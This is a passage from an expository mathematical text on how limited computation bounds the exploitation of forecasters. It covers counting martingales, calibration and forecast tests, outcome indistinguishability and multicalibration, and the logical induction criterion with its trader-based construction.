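Some natural strategies require counting. Suppose a trader has 25p and expects the next four bits to be 0011, 0101, 0110 or 1111. It can bet so that its capital in pounds always equals the proportion of possible continuations that lead to one of these four strings. After a 0, three of the eight continuations do, and the trader has 37.5p. After a 1, only one of the eight does, and it has 12.5p. If the four bits form one of the expected strings, it finishes with £1. The number of continuations grows exponentially with the length of the strings, and counting those that lead to an expected string may take too long for a polynomial-time trader.

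In *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes*, Hitchcock, Sekoni and Shafei (2025) define martingales that can use #P counts. The trader's capital equals, or is closely approximated by, a #P count divided by a power of two. These traders are at least as powerful as traders limited to polynomial time and no more powerful than traders limited to polynomial memory.

Some questions that remain open for polynomial-time traders have known answers for counting traders. Hitchcock and colleagues prove that BPP, the class of problems that randomized programs can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, has measure zero for counting traders. For polynomial-time traders, this is true if and only if BPP differs from EXP, which is unproven. For each input, the counting trader divides its capital between yes and no in proportion to the number of coin-flip sequences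 that lead the randomized program to each answer. Traders that can use the difference between two counts succeed in a similar way on BQP, the class of problems that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time.

Hitchcock and colleagues combine their results with earlier work to show that, if one-way functions exist, there are sequences on which a counting trader comes close to doubling its money every round on average, at least when measured at infinitely many points. On the same sequences, no polynomial-time trader's long-run growth exceeds a small fixed rate, which can be 0.7 per cent a round or lower.

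## Calibration and forecast tests with limited computation

An exploiter can sometimes profit from an agent just by comparing the agent's past prices with how often the tickets paid, without finding any pattern in the outcomes. Suppose that only 60 per cent of the tickets an agent prices at 70p pay out. An exploiter who sells the agent a ticket every time it quotes 70p pays out 60p on average, for an average profit of 10p a ticket. An agent is calibrated if 70 per cent of its 70p tickets pay, 20 per cent of its 20p tickets pay, and so on for every price.

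### Miscalibration as a losing bet

The statistician Philip Dawid proposed this standard for weather forecasters in 1982. People can fall far short of it. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits' forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a probability of 65 per cent to rosy scenarios, of which 15 per cent came true, and pessimists gave 70 per cent to bleak scenarios, of which 12 per cent came true. Suppose an exploiter had sold them tickets paying £1 if a scenario came true, priced at 65p for the optimists and 70p for the pessimists. The exploiter would have made an average of 50p a ticket from the optimists and 58p from the pessimists.

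One common measure of calibration error groups the days by the agent's price, adds up the price minus the payout within each group, and then sums the absolute values of these totals. The result, in pounds, is the most that someone trading one ticket a day could have made by choosing with hindsight whether to buy or sell at each price.

A calibrated forecaster can lose more money than a miscalibrated one. If dry and wet days alternate, a constant forecast of 50 per cent is calibrated but loses 50p every day to a trader who sees the pattern. A forecaster who gives rain a 10 per cent chance before each dry day and a 90 per cent chance before each wet one is miscalibrated, but loses only 10p a day to the same trader.

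Dawid later required forecasters to be calibrated on smaller sets of days as well, picked out by checking rules, as von Mises had done for random sequences. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that alternates between two dry days and two wet days. A constant forecast of a 50 per cent chance of rain is calibrated on all the days together, on the odd-numbered days and on the even-numbered days. But every day that follows two dry days is wet, so a checking rule that selects those days shows that the forecast is miscalibrated. A trader who buys a bet on rain on each of those days pays 50p and receives £1.

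A checking rule is therefore a simple trading strategy, and the class of permitted rules determines how strong the test is. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that for any countable list of rules, even the list of all computable ones, some forecasting method is calibrated on every rule whatever the weather does. The test requires the forecaster to get the probabilities of future outcomes right only if it allows all rules, computable or not.

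### Calibration without knowledge

The 2003 result extends a theorem that Foster and Vohra published in 1998. The theorem shows that a forecaster that knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated on every possible sequence of wet and dry days if it chooses its forecasts partly at random.

A forecaster who does not randomise cannot guarantee calibration. An adversary who controls the weather can make it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50 per cent and keep it dry otherwise. If a contract paying £1 when it rains is priced at the forecast, a trader who buys below 50p and sells at 50p or above makes at least 50p every day.

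Now suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 49 and 51 per cent, and the adversary must choose the weather before seeing the toss. The adversary can no longer match the weather to the forecast. If it rains on about half the days overall, it also rains on about half the days with each forecast, so each forecast differs from the actual frequency of rain by only about one percentage point. If it rains more often, the forecaster can raise both forecasts.

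The general proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature, meaning whatever produces the outcomes. The forecaster's loss is its calibration error. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, including any randomization, the forecaster could compute the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest permitted forecast and be almost perfectly calibrated. The minimax theorem then implies that the forecaster has a randomized strategy that does as well without the announcement.

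Alvaro Sandroni extended the argument in 2003 to every finite test, which takes n days of forecasts and outcomes and returns a pass or a fail. Suppose a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has at least a 99 per cent chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then some forecaster with no knowledge of them also has at least a 99 per cent chance of passing, on every sequence of outcomes. This is because a randomized strategy for Nature is a probability distribution over sequences, so a forecaster who heard it announced would know the true probabilities and would have at least a 99 per cent chance of passing.

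Sandroni's result requires the uninformed forecaster to know the test in advance. *Efficient Testing of Forecasts* (Chang and Lyuu, 2007) shows that the result fails if the forecaster does not know how many days the test lasts. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that compares two forecasters and can identify which one knows the true probabilities, if one of them does. An exploiter with better information is in the position of the informed forecaster, so passing every test based on one's own record does not protect against it.

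### Tests that take longer than the forecaster

Sandroni's theorem puts no limit on the forecaster's computation. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) shows that the theorem's conclusion changes when that computation is limited.

If a forecaster runs in time t(n), where n is the number of days so far, anyone with a little more time can simulate it and write down a sequence of outcomes, choosing for each day an outcome that the forecaster considers no more than 50 per cent likely. After seven days, the forecaster has given the whole sequence a probability of at most 1/128. In a test based on this sequence, every forecaster passes if the actual outcomes differ from it. If they match it, only forecasters that gave the sequence a probability of at least 1 per cent pass.

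Someone who knows the true probabilities has a less than 1 per cent chance of failing. The simulated forecaster is certain to fail if Nature produces the sequence.

A single sequence can defeat every forecaster with the same time limit. It targets them in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, so each forecaster gets infinitely many turns. By day 55, the first four have each had at least seven turns and have all dropped below 1 per cent. The construction resembles the one for a sequence on which every fast trader fails, and it takes a similar amount of computation. The test takes t(n) times a polynomial number of steps, and every forecaster that runs in time t(n) fails it once n is large enough. Fortnow and Vohra call this result unsurprising, since the test uses more computation than the forecasters. Their other two tests run much faster.

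### The factoring test

The factoring test reads the outcomes, written as zeros and ones, as a number m followed by a list of its possible factors. It has a threshold ε, such as 1 per cent.

1. If the list is not the correct prime factorization of m, the forecaster passes.
2. If the list is correct, multiply together the probabilities the forecaster gave to each outcome after m had appeared. The product is the probability it gave to the correct factors.
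3. If this probability is at least ε, the forecaster passes. Otherwise it fails.

For example, the outcomes might encode 1591, 43, 37. Once 1591 has appeared, the forecaster needs to give "43, 37" a probability of at least 1 per cent.

The test is fast because multiplying numbers and checking whether they are prime both take polynomial time. Adding filler days to the sequence makes the test's running time linear in the length of the sequence. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes at least 99 per cent of the time, for the same reason as before.

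An uninformed forecaster has to pass the test whatever Nature does, and Nature may always follow m with its correct factors. The forecaster must therefore give the correct factors of every m a probability of at least 1 per cent. Anyone who wants to factor m can then show m to the forecaster and draw each remaining digit at random, using the forecast probabilities. Each attempt produces the correct factors with a probability of at least 1 per cent, and they can be checked by multiplying them. About 460 attempts give a 99 per cent chance of success. A polynomial-time forecaster that could pass without knowledge would therefore provide a polynomial-time method for factoring, and nobody has found such a method for ordinary computers.

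Nature needs only ordinary computing power here, since it can pick two large primes at random and reveal their product before the primes. A forecaster that passed the test in this case could break many current cryptosystems. The forecaster is in the same position as the agent in the factoring bet, whose bookie chose the primes.

### A test that demands PSPACE

Fortnow and Vohra's third result uses interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a verifier with limited time that the answer to a problem is yes. The verifier asks the prover random questions and checks the replies. Adi Shamir showed that a polynomial-time verifier can check any yes answer to a PSPACE problem in this way, and that a dishonest prover has almost no chance of convincing the verifier when the true answer is no.

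In this test, the outcomes encode a problem, the verifier's random questions and the prover's answers. A forecaster fails if the verifier would accept the answers, the forecaster found all the questions hard to predict, and it gave the answers a combined probability of at most 1/n. For almost all random questions, only one series of answers would convince the verifier, so a forecaster that knows the true probabilities is unlikely to fail. An uninformed forecaster that can pass must give the convincing answers a combined probability of more than 1/n. Someone could then solve any problem in PSPACE by using its forecasts to play the prover and repeating the conversation a number of times proportional to n, even though the test itself runs in linear time.

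### When Nature is also limited

In these results, Nature can produce outcomes that are hard to predict. *Can theories be tested?* (Chung, Lui and Pass, 2013) uses definitions from cryptography to study the case where Nature runs in polynomial time. It proves that for any polynomial-time test that informed forecasters pass, some uninformed polynomial-time forecaster also passes with high probability.

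This is compatible with Fortnow and Vohra's first result, because the forecaster's polynomial time bound can be larger than the test's. It is also compatible with the factoring test if Nature has to compute each day's probabilities from past outcomes alone, since Nature would then have to factor m as well. If Nature instead picks the primes first and keeps them secret, it has a trapdoor and doesn't need to factor m. So an agent can pass every test of this kind in polynomial time if it has more time than the test and Nature has no such secret information.

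### Predictions that a class of tests cannot tell from reality

The tests so far concern a sequence of days, but similar ideas apply to predictions about a population, such as each patient's chance of surviving five years. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares two sources of data. One pairs each patient's file with the real outcome, and the other pairs it with an outcome drawn at random using the predicted probability. A distinguisher is a program that reads a file and an outcome and outputs 0 or 1. The predictions are outcome indistinguishable for a class of distinguishers if, for each one, the probability of outputting 1 differs between the two sources by at most ε.

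This limits a trader's profit. A trader might read each patient's file and decide whether to buy, at the agent's price, a ticket that pays £1 if the patient survives. A corresponding distinguisher outputs 1 when the trader would buy and the patient survives. The difference between its two probabilities of outputting 1 equals the trader's average gain or loss per patient. If ε is 0.01 and this distinguisher belongs to the class, the trader makes at most 1p per patient on average.

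Predictions can meet this standard and still be far from the truth. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no distinguisher in the class can tell which are which. Pricing every ticket at 50p is then safe against the whole class, but someone with enough computation to tell the patients apart can make 50p on each ticket.

Dwork and colleagues show that when distinguishers can also see the prediction for the patient, the standard is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated within every group in some collection, which might include women over 60 and any other group that a small program can pick out. These groups play the same role as Dawid's checking rules. If distinguishers cannot see the predictions, the standard is equivalent to multiaccuracy, which requires only that the average prediction be right in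 each group.

### How the cost grows with the class

To build such a predictor, we can start with any predictions and look for a test that distinguishes them from reality. If such a distinguisher exists, it shows which predictions are too high or too low, so we adjust them slightly in the right direction and repeat. Each adjustment reduces the average squared distance from the true probabilities by at least about ε². That distance starts at no more than 1, so the process ends after at most about 1/ε² adjustments, or 10,000 if ε is 0.01. The predictor only has to run the distinguishers used along the way, so if each has a circuit (a network of basic logical operations) of size s, the predictor needs one of size about s/ε², however complicated the real causes of survival are.

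Recent work gives more detail on how much computation is needed when there are more than two possible outcomes. According to *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026), a multiaccurate predictor for k possible outcomes needs only about log(k)/ε² functions from the class. Multicalibration can require far more computation. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) gives a construction whose size still grows in proportion to the size of the distinguishers, but it also sorts the inputs into groups, whose number grows in proportion to 1/ε for two outcomes and (1/ε)⁷ for eight.

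The agent also needs data. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, report an earlier result that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of distinguishers, and replace this with a more exact measure of the class's complexity. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) proves that being both calibrated and multiaccurate to within an error of ε takes at least about ε^(−5/2) examples, which is 100,000 for ε = 0.01 if we ignore constant factors. Even when a small predictor exists, it may be hard to find. The simplest method tries every distinguisher in the class at each step, and the number of circuits of size s grows exponentially with s.

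If patients arrive at random from a fixed population, the agent doesn't need to randomize its predictions as it does against an adversary. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) gives a method that may use randomness during training but produces a fixed predictor. The paper also extends the method to any finite family of bounded tests.

The predictor's size grows sharply if a distinguisher can query predictions for other patients before producing its output. Each adjusted predictor may then have to contain a copy of the previous one for every query. With q queries, the size in Dwork and colleagues' construction grows to about s × q^(c/ε²) for some constant c.

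They also prove that some increase of this kind is unavoidable, under an assumption about how hard it is to count cliques. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all linked to one another, and counting cliques seems to get much harder as they get larger. Suppose some "patients" stand for questions about the number of four-point cliques in a network, and others for questions about five-point cliques. A distinguisher that can query the predictor can work out a five-point answer by querying it on several four-point questions, so it can check an answer it didn't have time to compute alone. A chain of such fast distinguishers forces the predictor to solve the hardest problem in the chain.

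The assumption about cliques used to follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it lost its main support when that hypothesis was disproved. Dwork and colleagues prove a similar result for much smaller ε, assuming only that BPP ≠ PSPACE. The danger for an agent that quotes prices is a trader who asks for many quotes before trading, and so uses the agent's own computation to find its mistakes.

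### The price of calibration against an adversary

With only two outcomes, calibration against an adversary takes little computation. The classical methods keep the calibration error after T days to around T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, a trader who looks only at the agent's prices can make about £10,000 in a million days at one ticket a day, or 1p a ticket. Dagan and colleagues proved in 2025 that a slightly smaller power of T is possible, but their proof did not provide an efficient method. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives one that takes about T^(7/2) × log T steps, which is polynomial but comes to about 2 × 10²² steps for a million days. No method can reduce the error below about T^0.54, or roughly £1,800 over the same period.

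Forecasts with many possible outcomes are more difficult. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, studied a form of calibration that treats nearby forecasts as nearly the same, which allows the forecaster to do without randomness. They showed that an efficient method for it would also compute approximate Nash equilibria, in which neither player of a game can gain much by changing strategy. The argument runs as follows:

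1. Take a game between two players, and each day ask the forecaster for the probability of each pair of moves.
2. Let each player choose a move that is close to the best response to the forecast of the other player's move, and report the two moves to the forecaster as the day's outcome.
3. The forecasts can be calibrated only if, on most days, they are close to the probabilities with which the players actually move.
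4. On those days, each player is responding almost optimally to what the other really does, so the two strategies form an approximate equilibrium.

Computing such equilibria is complete for the complexity class PPAD, and most complexity theorists believe that no polynomial-time method exists, even with randomness. If they are right, the result rules out methods whose running time is polynomial in both the number of outcomes d and the precision 1/ε.

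Weak calibration also offers less protection than ordinary calibration. Suppose the forecast is 49.9 per cent before every dry day and 50.1 per cent before every wet one. A weak test with grid points 10 percentage points apart treats both as almost exactly 50 per cent and gives an average error of about 0.005. A trader who can tell the two prices apart makes 49.9p every day.

Randomized forecasters can avoid Hazan and Kakade's obstacle. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) explains that a deterministic forecaster has to find a fixed point, a forecast that stays correct after the world responds to it, and that this is as hard as finding an equilibrium. A randomized forecaster only has to solve a minimax problem, which takes polynomial time.

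Older methods needed about (1/ε)^d days to bring the average error down to ε. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) reduced this to roughly d^(1/ε²), which is polynomial in d for any fixed ε. Peng's forecaster picks at random among several simple forecasters, each of which reports how often each outcome occurred over some recent period, and it needs very little computation each day.

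Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, improved the figure to about d^(1/ε) with an even simpler method. Each day, the forecaster stores an average of the past outcomes, with weights 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on from the newest to the oldest. It then forecasts one of its stored averages, chosen at random with the same weights. After two dry days and a wet one, the stored averages are 0, 0 and 65 per cent, so the next forecast is 65 per cent with probability 0.65 and zero otherwise. The same method handles d separate yes-or-no events at once, such as rain in each of d cities, for which all earlier methods needed exponentially many days.

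If we ignore constants in the exponents, then with a thousand outcomes and ε = 0.1, the older methods need about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ days, Peng's method about 10³⁰⁰, and Fishelson and Mohri's about 10³⁰. Peng also proved that with d outcomes, every method needs at least roughly d^(log(1/ε)) days, however much it computes. This exceeds any polynomial in d if ε has to shrink as d grows.

A forecaster can meet a weaker standard than calibration if it knows how people will use its forecasts. In an example from Fishelson and Mohri, a planner makes $100 from a picnic if it stays dry and loses $900 if it rains, so the planner only needs to know whether the chance of rain is above 10 per cent. Several weaker standards protect decisions like this one and take fewer days to reach. An agent that trades with anyone cannot generally rely on these standards, because a trader may use any rule for turning prices into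 bets, and the calibration error equals the profit of the best such rule.

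## The logical induction criterion

Small Dutch books, betting strategies and calibration checks each exploit one kind of weakness in an agent's prices. An exploiter with polynomial time could use all of them, and could also bet on mathematical claims that nobody will settle for years. The logical induction criterion, introduced by Garrabrant and colleagues, defines coherence against all such exploiters at once. It requires that no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits from an agent's prices while risking only a limited amount. Hacking and Eells had both called for a weaker Dutch book test that limited reasoners could pass, and the criterion is the most developed version of such a test. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to how to assign something like probabilities to statements an agent has not yet proved or disproved.

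### Prices, proofs and traders

Every day, the agent publishes a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence of a formal language. The sentences can be about numbers, the output of computer programs or the agent's own prices. Each sentence has a ticket that pays £1 if the sentence is true, and the agent will buy or sell any number of tickets at its published price. A program must be able to compute the prices, however slowly. Garrabrant and colleagues call the series of daily price lists a market, and they call a market that meets their criterion a logical inductor.

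The proofs come from a deductive process, a program that releases a finite list of theorems each day and never withdraws one. By day n, for example, it might have released every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

A world is plausible if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem released so far true. It can otherwise break the laws of arithmetic. Before any theorem about a remote digit of pi is released, the digit is 3 in some plausible worlds, 7 in others, and both in others still.

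A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy on each day n, using a number of steps polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula that uses the market's prices up to that day to determine how many tickets to buy or sell. It can combine prices and fixed numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and a restricted form of division. The time limit covers producing the formula but not computing the prices, which may take far longer.

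To measure a trader's success, we add its cash to the value of its tickets in each plausible world, every day. The trader exploits the market if these totals never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. For example, suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50p, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the sentence is proved on day 10, the trader has spent £4.50 by day 9 and would lose it all in a world where the sentence is false. From day 10, the sentence is true in every plausible world. The trader is then £5 ahead and gains another 50p every day, so it exploits the market.

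A trader can also profit from bets that never settle. Suppose it buys ten tickets on A at 20p each and ten on B at 30p each, for £5 in total. If the deductive process then releases "A or B", the tickets are worth at least £10 in every plausible world, even if nobody ever proves A or B separately. Under the definition, this is a gain of at least £5.

### Why strategies must be continuous

Using a method due to Kurt Gödel, logicians can construct sentences that refer to their own prices, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50p". If the agent prices this sentence at 40p, it is true and each buyer makes 60p. If the agent prices it at 50p or more, it is false and each seller makes at least 50p. A trader that buys below 50p and sells otherwise therefore makes at least 50p at any price. With a new sentence of this kind every day, this trader could exploit every possible market, so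 no agent could meet the criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring strategies to be continuous, so a very small change in price causes only a very small change in the trade. A continuous version of the same trader might buy one ticket at 49p or less, sell one at 51p or more, and adjust the amount steadily in between. It would buy half a ticket at 49.5p and do nothing at 50p. Any continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another has a price in between where it does neither, and the agent can choose that price.

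If there is one such sentence for each day, the agent's price for it approaches 50p. If the sentences use a threshold of 80p instead, the price approaches 80p and eventually gets so close that no permitted trader can tell which side it is on. If the share of days on which the price is just below 80p settles, it settles at about 80 per cent.

Continuity in effect lets traders see prices only to limited precision. This restriction is necessary, but it excludes an exploiter who could read the exact price, trade according to which side of 50p it fell on, and still make about 50p from each of these sentences.

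### A trader that buys a sentence and its negation

The simplest trader looks for a sentence φ where the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to less than £1. It buys tickets on both, and the number of each equals the shortfall in pounds. If the prices add up to £1 or more, it does nothing. Its first four days might go as follows.

| Day | Price of φ | Price of "not φ" | Tickets bought on each | Cost | Certain value | Total profit |
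|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30p | 50p | 0.2 | 16p | 20p | 4p |
| 2 | 40p | 50p | 0.1 | 9p | 10p | 5p |
| 3 | 45p | 60p | 0 | 0p | 0p | 5p |
| 4 | 35p | 35p | 0.3 | 21p | 30p | 14p |

In every plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so a pair of tickets is worth £1 from the moment the trader buys it. The trader's profit is the same in all plausible worlds and never falls. The trader can make this profit without working out whether φ is true, or even what it means.

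If the shortfall reached 10p on infinitely many days, the trader would make at least 1p on each of them and so exploit the market. In a logical inductor, this can therefore happen on only finitely many days. A trader that cannot lose can also raise its stakes. If it multiplies its purchases on day n by 2ⁿ, its profit that day is 2ⁿ times the square of the shortfall. The shortfall must then eventually stay below 2^(−n/2) pounds, which for day 40 is about a millionth of a pound, though the criterion doesn't determine when this begins.

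A similar trader works when the relation between the sentences has to be proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the agent's prices for the three possible outputs on input n add up to 90p on day n. A trader can buy all three tickets and wait until exactly one of them pays out in every plausible world. The three prices must therefore approach a total of £1, even if the agent doesn't know which output is correct. Likewise, if exactly three of seven sentences are always true, the seven prices must approach a total of £3.

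### Prices settle down

If the price of φ keeps falling below 40p and rising above 60p forever, a trader could buy a ticket each time the price is low and sell it when the price is high. To make this strategy continuous, the trader starts buying when the price falls below 45p and holds a full ticket by the time the price reaches 40p. The trader starts selling above 55p and has sold everything by 60p.

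Each complete cycle earns at least 10p. The trader never holds more than one ticket, so it is never more than 50p down. A logical inductor's prices cannot keep swinging like this forever, because the trader would then exploit the market. The same argument works for any two price levels, so the price of every sentence must settle at some limit.

The proof depends on the cap on holdings. A trader that bought 10 tickets in the first cycle, 100 in the second, 1,000 in the third and so on would make money every time it sold. But its possible losses would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

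### Patterns that run ahead of their proofs

An agent could eventually price every theorem correctly by waiting for its proof and then raising the price to £1. The criterion requires the agent to recognize many theorems before it has their proofs.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this for all inputs at once. Each input still has its own proof, because running the program on input n shows the output. The program is so slow that the deductive process releases the proof for input n only on day 2ⁿ. But the sentence "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, so a trader can bet on it on day n.

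If the agent priced the nth sentence below 90p on day n for infinitely many n, a trader could buy one ticket, wait for the proof, collect £1 and then look for another underpriced ticket. The trader would make at least 10p each time and never risk more than 90p. Its limited computing time may keep it from noticing a proof until long after the release, but this only delays the next purchase. The agent must therefore price the nth sentence close to £1 by day n, for all n beyond some point. If that point comes before day 30, the agent is nearly certain on day 30 of a result that the deductive process will confirm on day 1,073,741,824.

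Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan often stated results without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before checking it.

The trader in this proof makes money extremely slowly. If it buys its first ticket on day 10, the proof arrives on day 1,024. If it buys another that day, it has to wait until day 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits, and by then it may have made only 20p. Garrabrant and colleagues note that cleverer traders could profit sooner, but the criterion requires only that total profit has no upper limit.

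The theorem covers every sequence of provable sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time, including "this program eventually stops" for a sequence of programs that all stop. A sequence that mixes true and false sentences needs a different argument.

### Sentences that look random

Let the nth sentence state that the digit of pi in decimal place 10ⁿ is 7, which no known method can settle in time polynomial in n. A reasonable agent would price each sentence at about 10p until it could find the answer, and the criterion requires this if the digits look random to the traders. They look random if, in the long run, 10 per cent of the sentences are true, both overall and on any infinite set of days that a permitted strategy can select.

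Suppose the agent prices these sentences at 6p on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a ticket on some of those days, never holding more than one unsettled ticket at a time. Because a permitted strategy selects the days on which it buys, about 10 per cent of the tickets must pay. A thousand tickets would cost £60 and return about £100, and the profit would keep growing. If the agent charged 14p instead, a trader could make money by selling. The day-n price of the nth sentence must therefore approach 10p. When the digit later becomes known, the price of that sentence moves to zero or £1.

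Nobody has proved that the digits of pi look random in this sense. If some fast method could predict them even slightly better than chance, a trader could use it, and the agent's prices would have to reflect the same information. The theorem about provable patterns is the special case in which the long-run frequency is 100 per cent.

### Coherence in the limit, calibration and self-trust

The limits of a logical inductor's prices form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. If the price of a proved sentence settled at 95p, a trader could buy a ticket on it every day and make about 5p each time. If A and B were mutually exclusive and the limiting prices broke the addition law, a trader could repeat the corresponding Dutch book every day.

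Some sentences can never be proved or disproved from the axioms, and their prices must stay away from zero and £1 in the limit. If the price of such a sentence sank towards zero, a trader could buy one ticket for at most 50p, another for at most 25p, another for at most 12.5p and so on, collecting an unlimited number of tickets for no more than £1 in total. Since no proof ever rules the sentence out, there is always a plausible world where all the tickets bought so far pay, and the trader's net worth in such worlds grows without limit. The definition counts this as exploitation even though the trader may never receive any of the money.

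The logical induction criterion is stricter than classical coherence in one respect, because no fixed list of prices can satisfy it, even a coherent one. Consider an infinite series of sentences for which the axioms allow every combination of true and false. The first m sentences have 2ᵐ such combinations, whose prices add up to £1, so a ticket on at least one of them costs no more than 1/2ᵐ pounds. If the prices never change, a trader can invest £1 in one such low-priced combination after another, selling each set of tickets for what it paid. When m is 20, the trader can eventually buy about a million tickets on a single combination. They are worth about £1 million in some plausible world, and the trader never risks more than its £1. The limiting prices of a logical inductor would therefore fail the criterion if an agent quoted them every day.

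Logical inductors are also calibrated in a limited sense. Among the days when the price is about 80p, the share of true sentences settles at about 80 per cent if it settles at all. It may not settle if, for example, the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each group is all true or all false depending on a digit of pi that is too hard to compute. A price of 50p is right for each sentence when the agent sets it, but after a billion true sentences in a row, nearly all the agent's 50p tickets will have paid. In such cases the criterion guarantees only that the agent's average error keeps returning close to zero. The average does settle at zero on any selection of days far enough apart for the traders to learn each result before the next prediction.

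A logical inductor's prices can also express expectations about its own later prices. Today's price approaches the price the agent expects to quote later, so the agent does not foresee changing its mind in a particular direction. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, point out that an agent could meet this condition without trusting its later judgement. It could price φ at 50p while expecting to price it later at zero if it is true and £1 if it is false. The criterion excludes this too. Conditional on its later price for φ being above 95p, a logical inductor prices φ today at about 95p or more. This holds only if the agent learns the later price approximately. If it knew the exact price, it could work out whether a sentence about that price was true, and its later self might still be wrong about that sentence.

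### What the criterion permits

A trader exploits the market only if its possible profits have no upper limit, so a logical inductor can lose any finite amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. An agent could set every price to zero on day 23 and still satisfy the criterion. A trader could then buy a billion tickets on "1 + 1 = 2" for nothing and make £1 billion, but it could not repeat the trade indefinitely.

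The agent can make smaller mistakes on any day. On day 17, for example, it might price "φ and ψ" at 12p and ψ alone at 1p. Anyone who bought the ticket on ψ and sold the ticket on "φ and ψ" would make at least 11p.

The criterion also sets no deadline for correcting mistakes. For each pattern, there is a day after which the agent's prices stay within a penny of the right values, but no single day need work for all patterns, and no computable rule can give the day for every theorem. An agent could quote nonsensical prices for 10¹⁰⁰ days and still be a logical inductor, as long as its later prices were good enough. Nobody can therefore tell from an agent's record so far alone whether it meets the criterion.

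### Whether this is too weak to count as coherence

De Finetti's test applies to prices quoted today, while the logical induction criterion doesn't limit the prices on any particular day. Critics can reasonably object that the criterion isn't a standard of coherence, because a reasoner could satisfy it and still quote nonsensical prices for a lifetime.

Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that their criterion captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" under limits on deduction. They list 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from an agent uncertain about logic. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, being computable and being hard to exploit, and ten more follow, including calibration and self-trust. The laws of probability support de Finetti's test in a similar way, since they follow from it. But most of the ten properties also hold only in the limit,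 so they show that the criterion has many consequences but not that it constrains today's prices.

Some of the weakness is unavoidable. If two patterns agree for the first million days and then differ, an agent can't tell during those days which one it is facing. An agent that has to learn every pattern a polynomial-time program can detect will therefore make some mistakes very late. This explains why there is no common deadline for all patterns, but it doesn't justify letting simple mistakes last as long. An agent that can recognize "p and not-p" as a contradiction on the first day could still charge 50p for that sentence for a million days and satisfy the criterion.

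Long-run standards can sometimes constrain short-run behavior. In *Speed-Optimal Induction and Dynamic Coherence*, Nielsen and Wofsey study forecasts of how often something happens in the long run. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had defended forecasting methods on the ground that they converge to the correct frequency if there is one. Convergence is compatible with any finite number of bad forecasts, so this defense faces the same objection as logical induction. Nielsen and Wofsey consider methods that are speed-optimal, meaning that no rival is at least as fast in every case and faster in some. They prove that speed-optimal convergence brings short-run dynamic coherence, a condition on how an agent's forecasts at different times fit together. The logical induction criterion has no speed requirement, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but it suggests that adding one could make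 the criterion stricter.

One can also test an agent's current prices separately. Dragonevskiy's small-book test would immediately detect the 12p and 1p prices on day 17, although it doesn't require the agent to learn over time. Another option is to limit the agent's total losses, as with the agent that averaged several methods of forecasting the digits of pi. The criterion includes no such limit, but a particular market that satisfies it may have one for each trader.

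## Building a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit

A program can meet the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by describing one, which sets its prices each day by first working out how the traders would respond to them. On day n, the program takes four steps:

1. It runs the first n traders on a list of all polynomial-time traders and collects their strategies for the day.
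2. It scales down any trade that could cost a trader more than its budget in some plausible world.
3. It adds the scaled strategies together, giving smaller weights to traders further down the list. The result is a single combined trader.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ pounds that day, in any world.

### Prices that defeat one known trader

The search for prices is easiest to follow when the agent faces only one trader and knows its strategy. The strategy determines how many tickets the trader will buy at each price, so the agent can look for a price at which the trader buys none. If the trader would buy at every price, the agent can charge £1, since a ticket that costs £1 never makes a profit. If the trader would sell at every price, the agent can pay nothing for the tickets.

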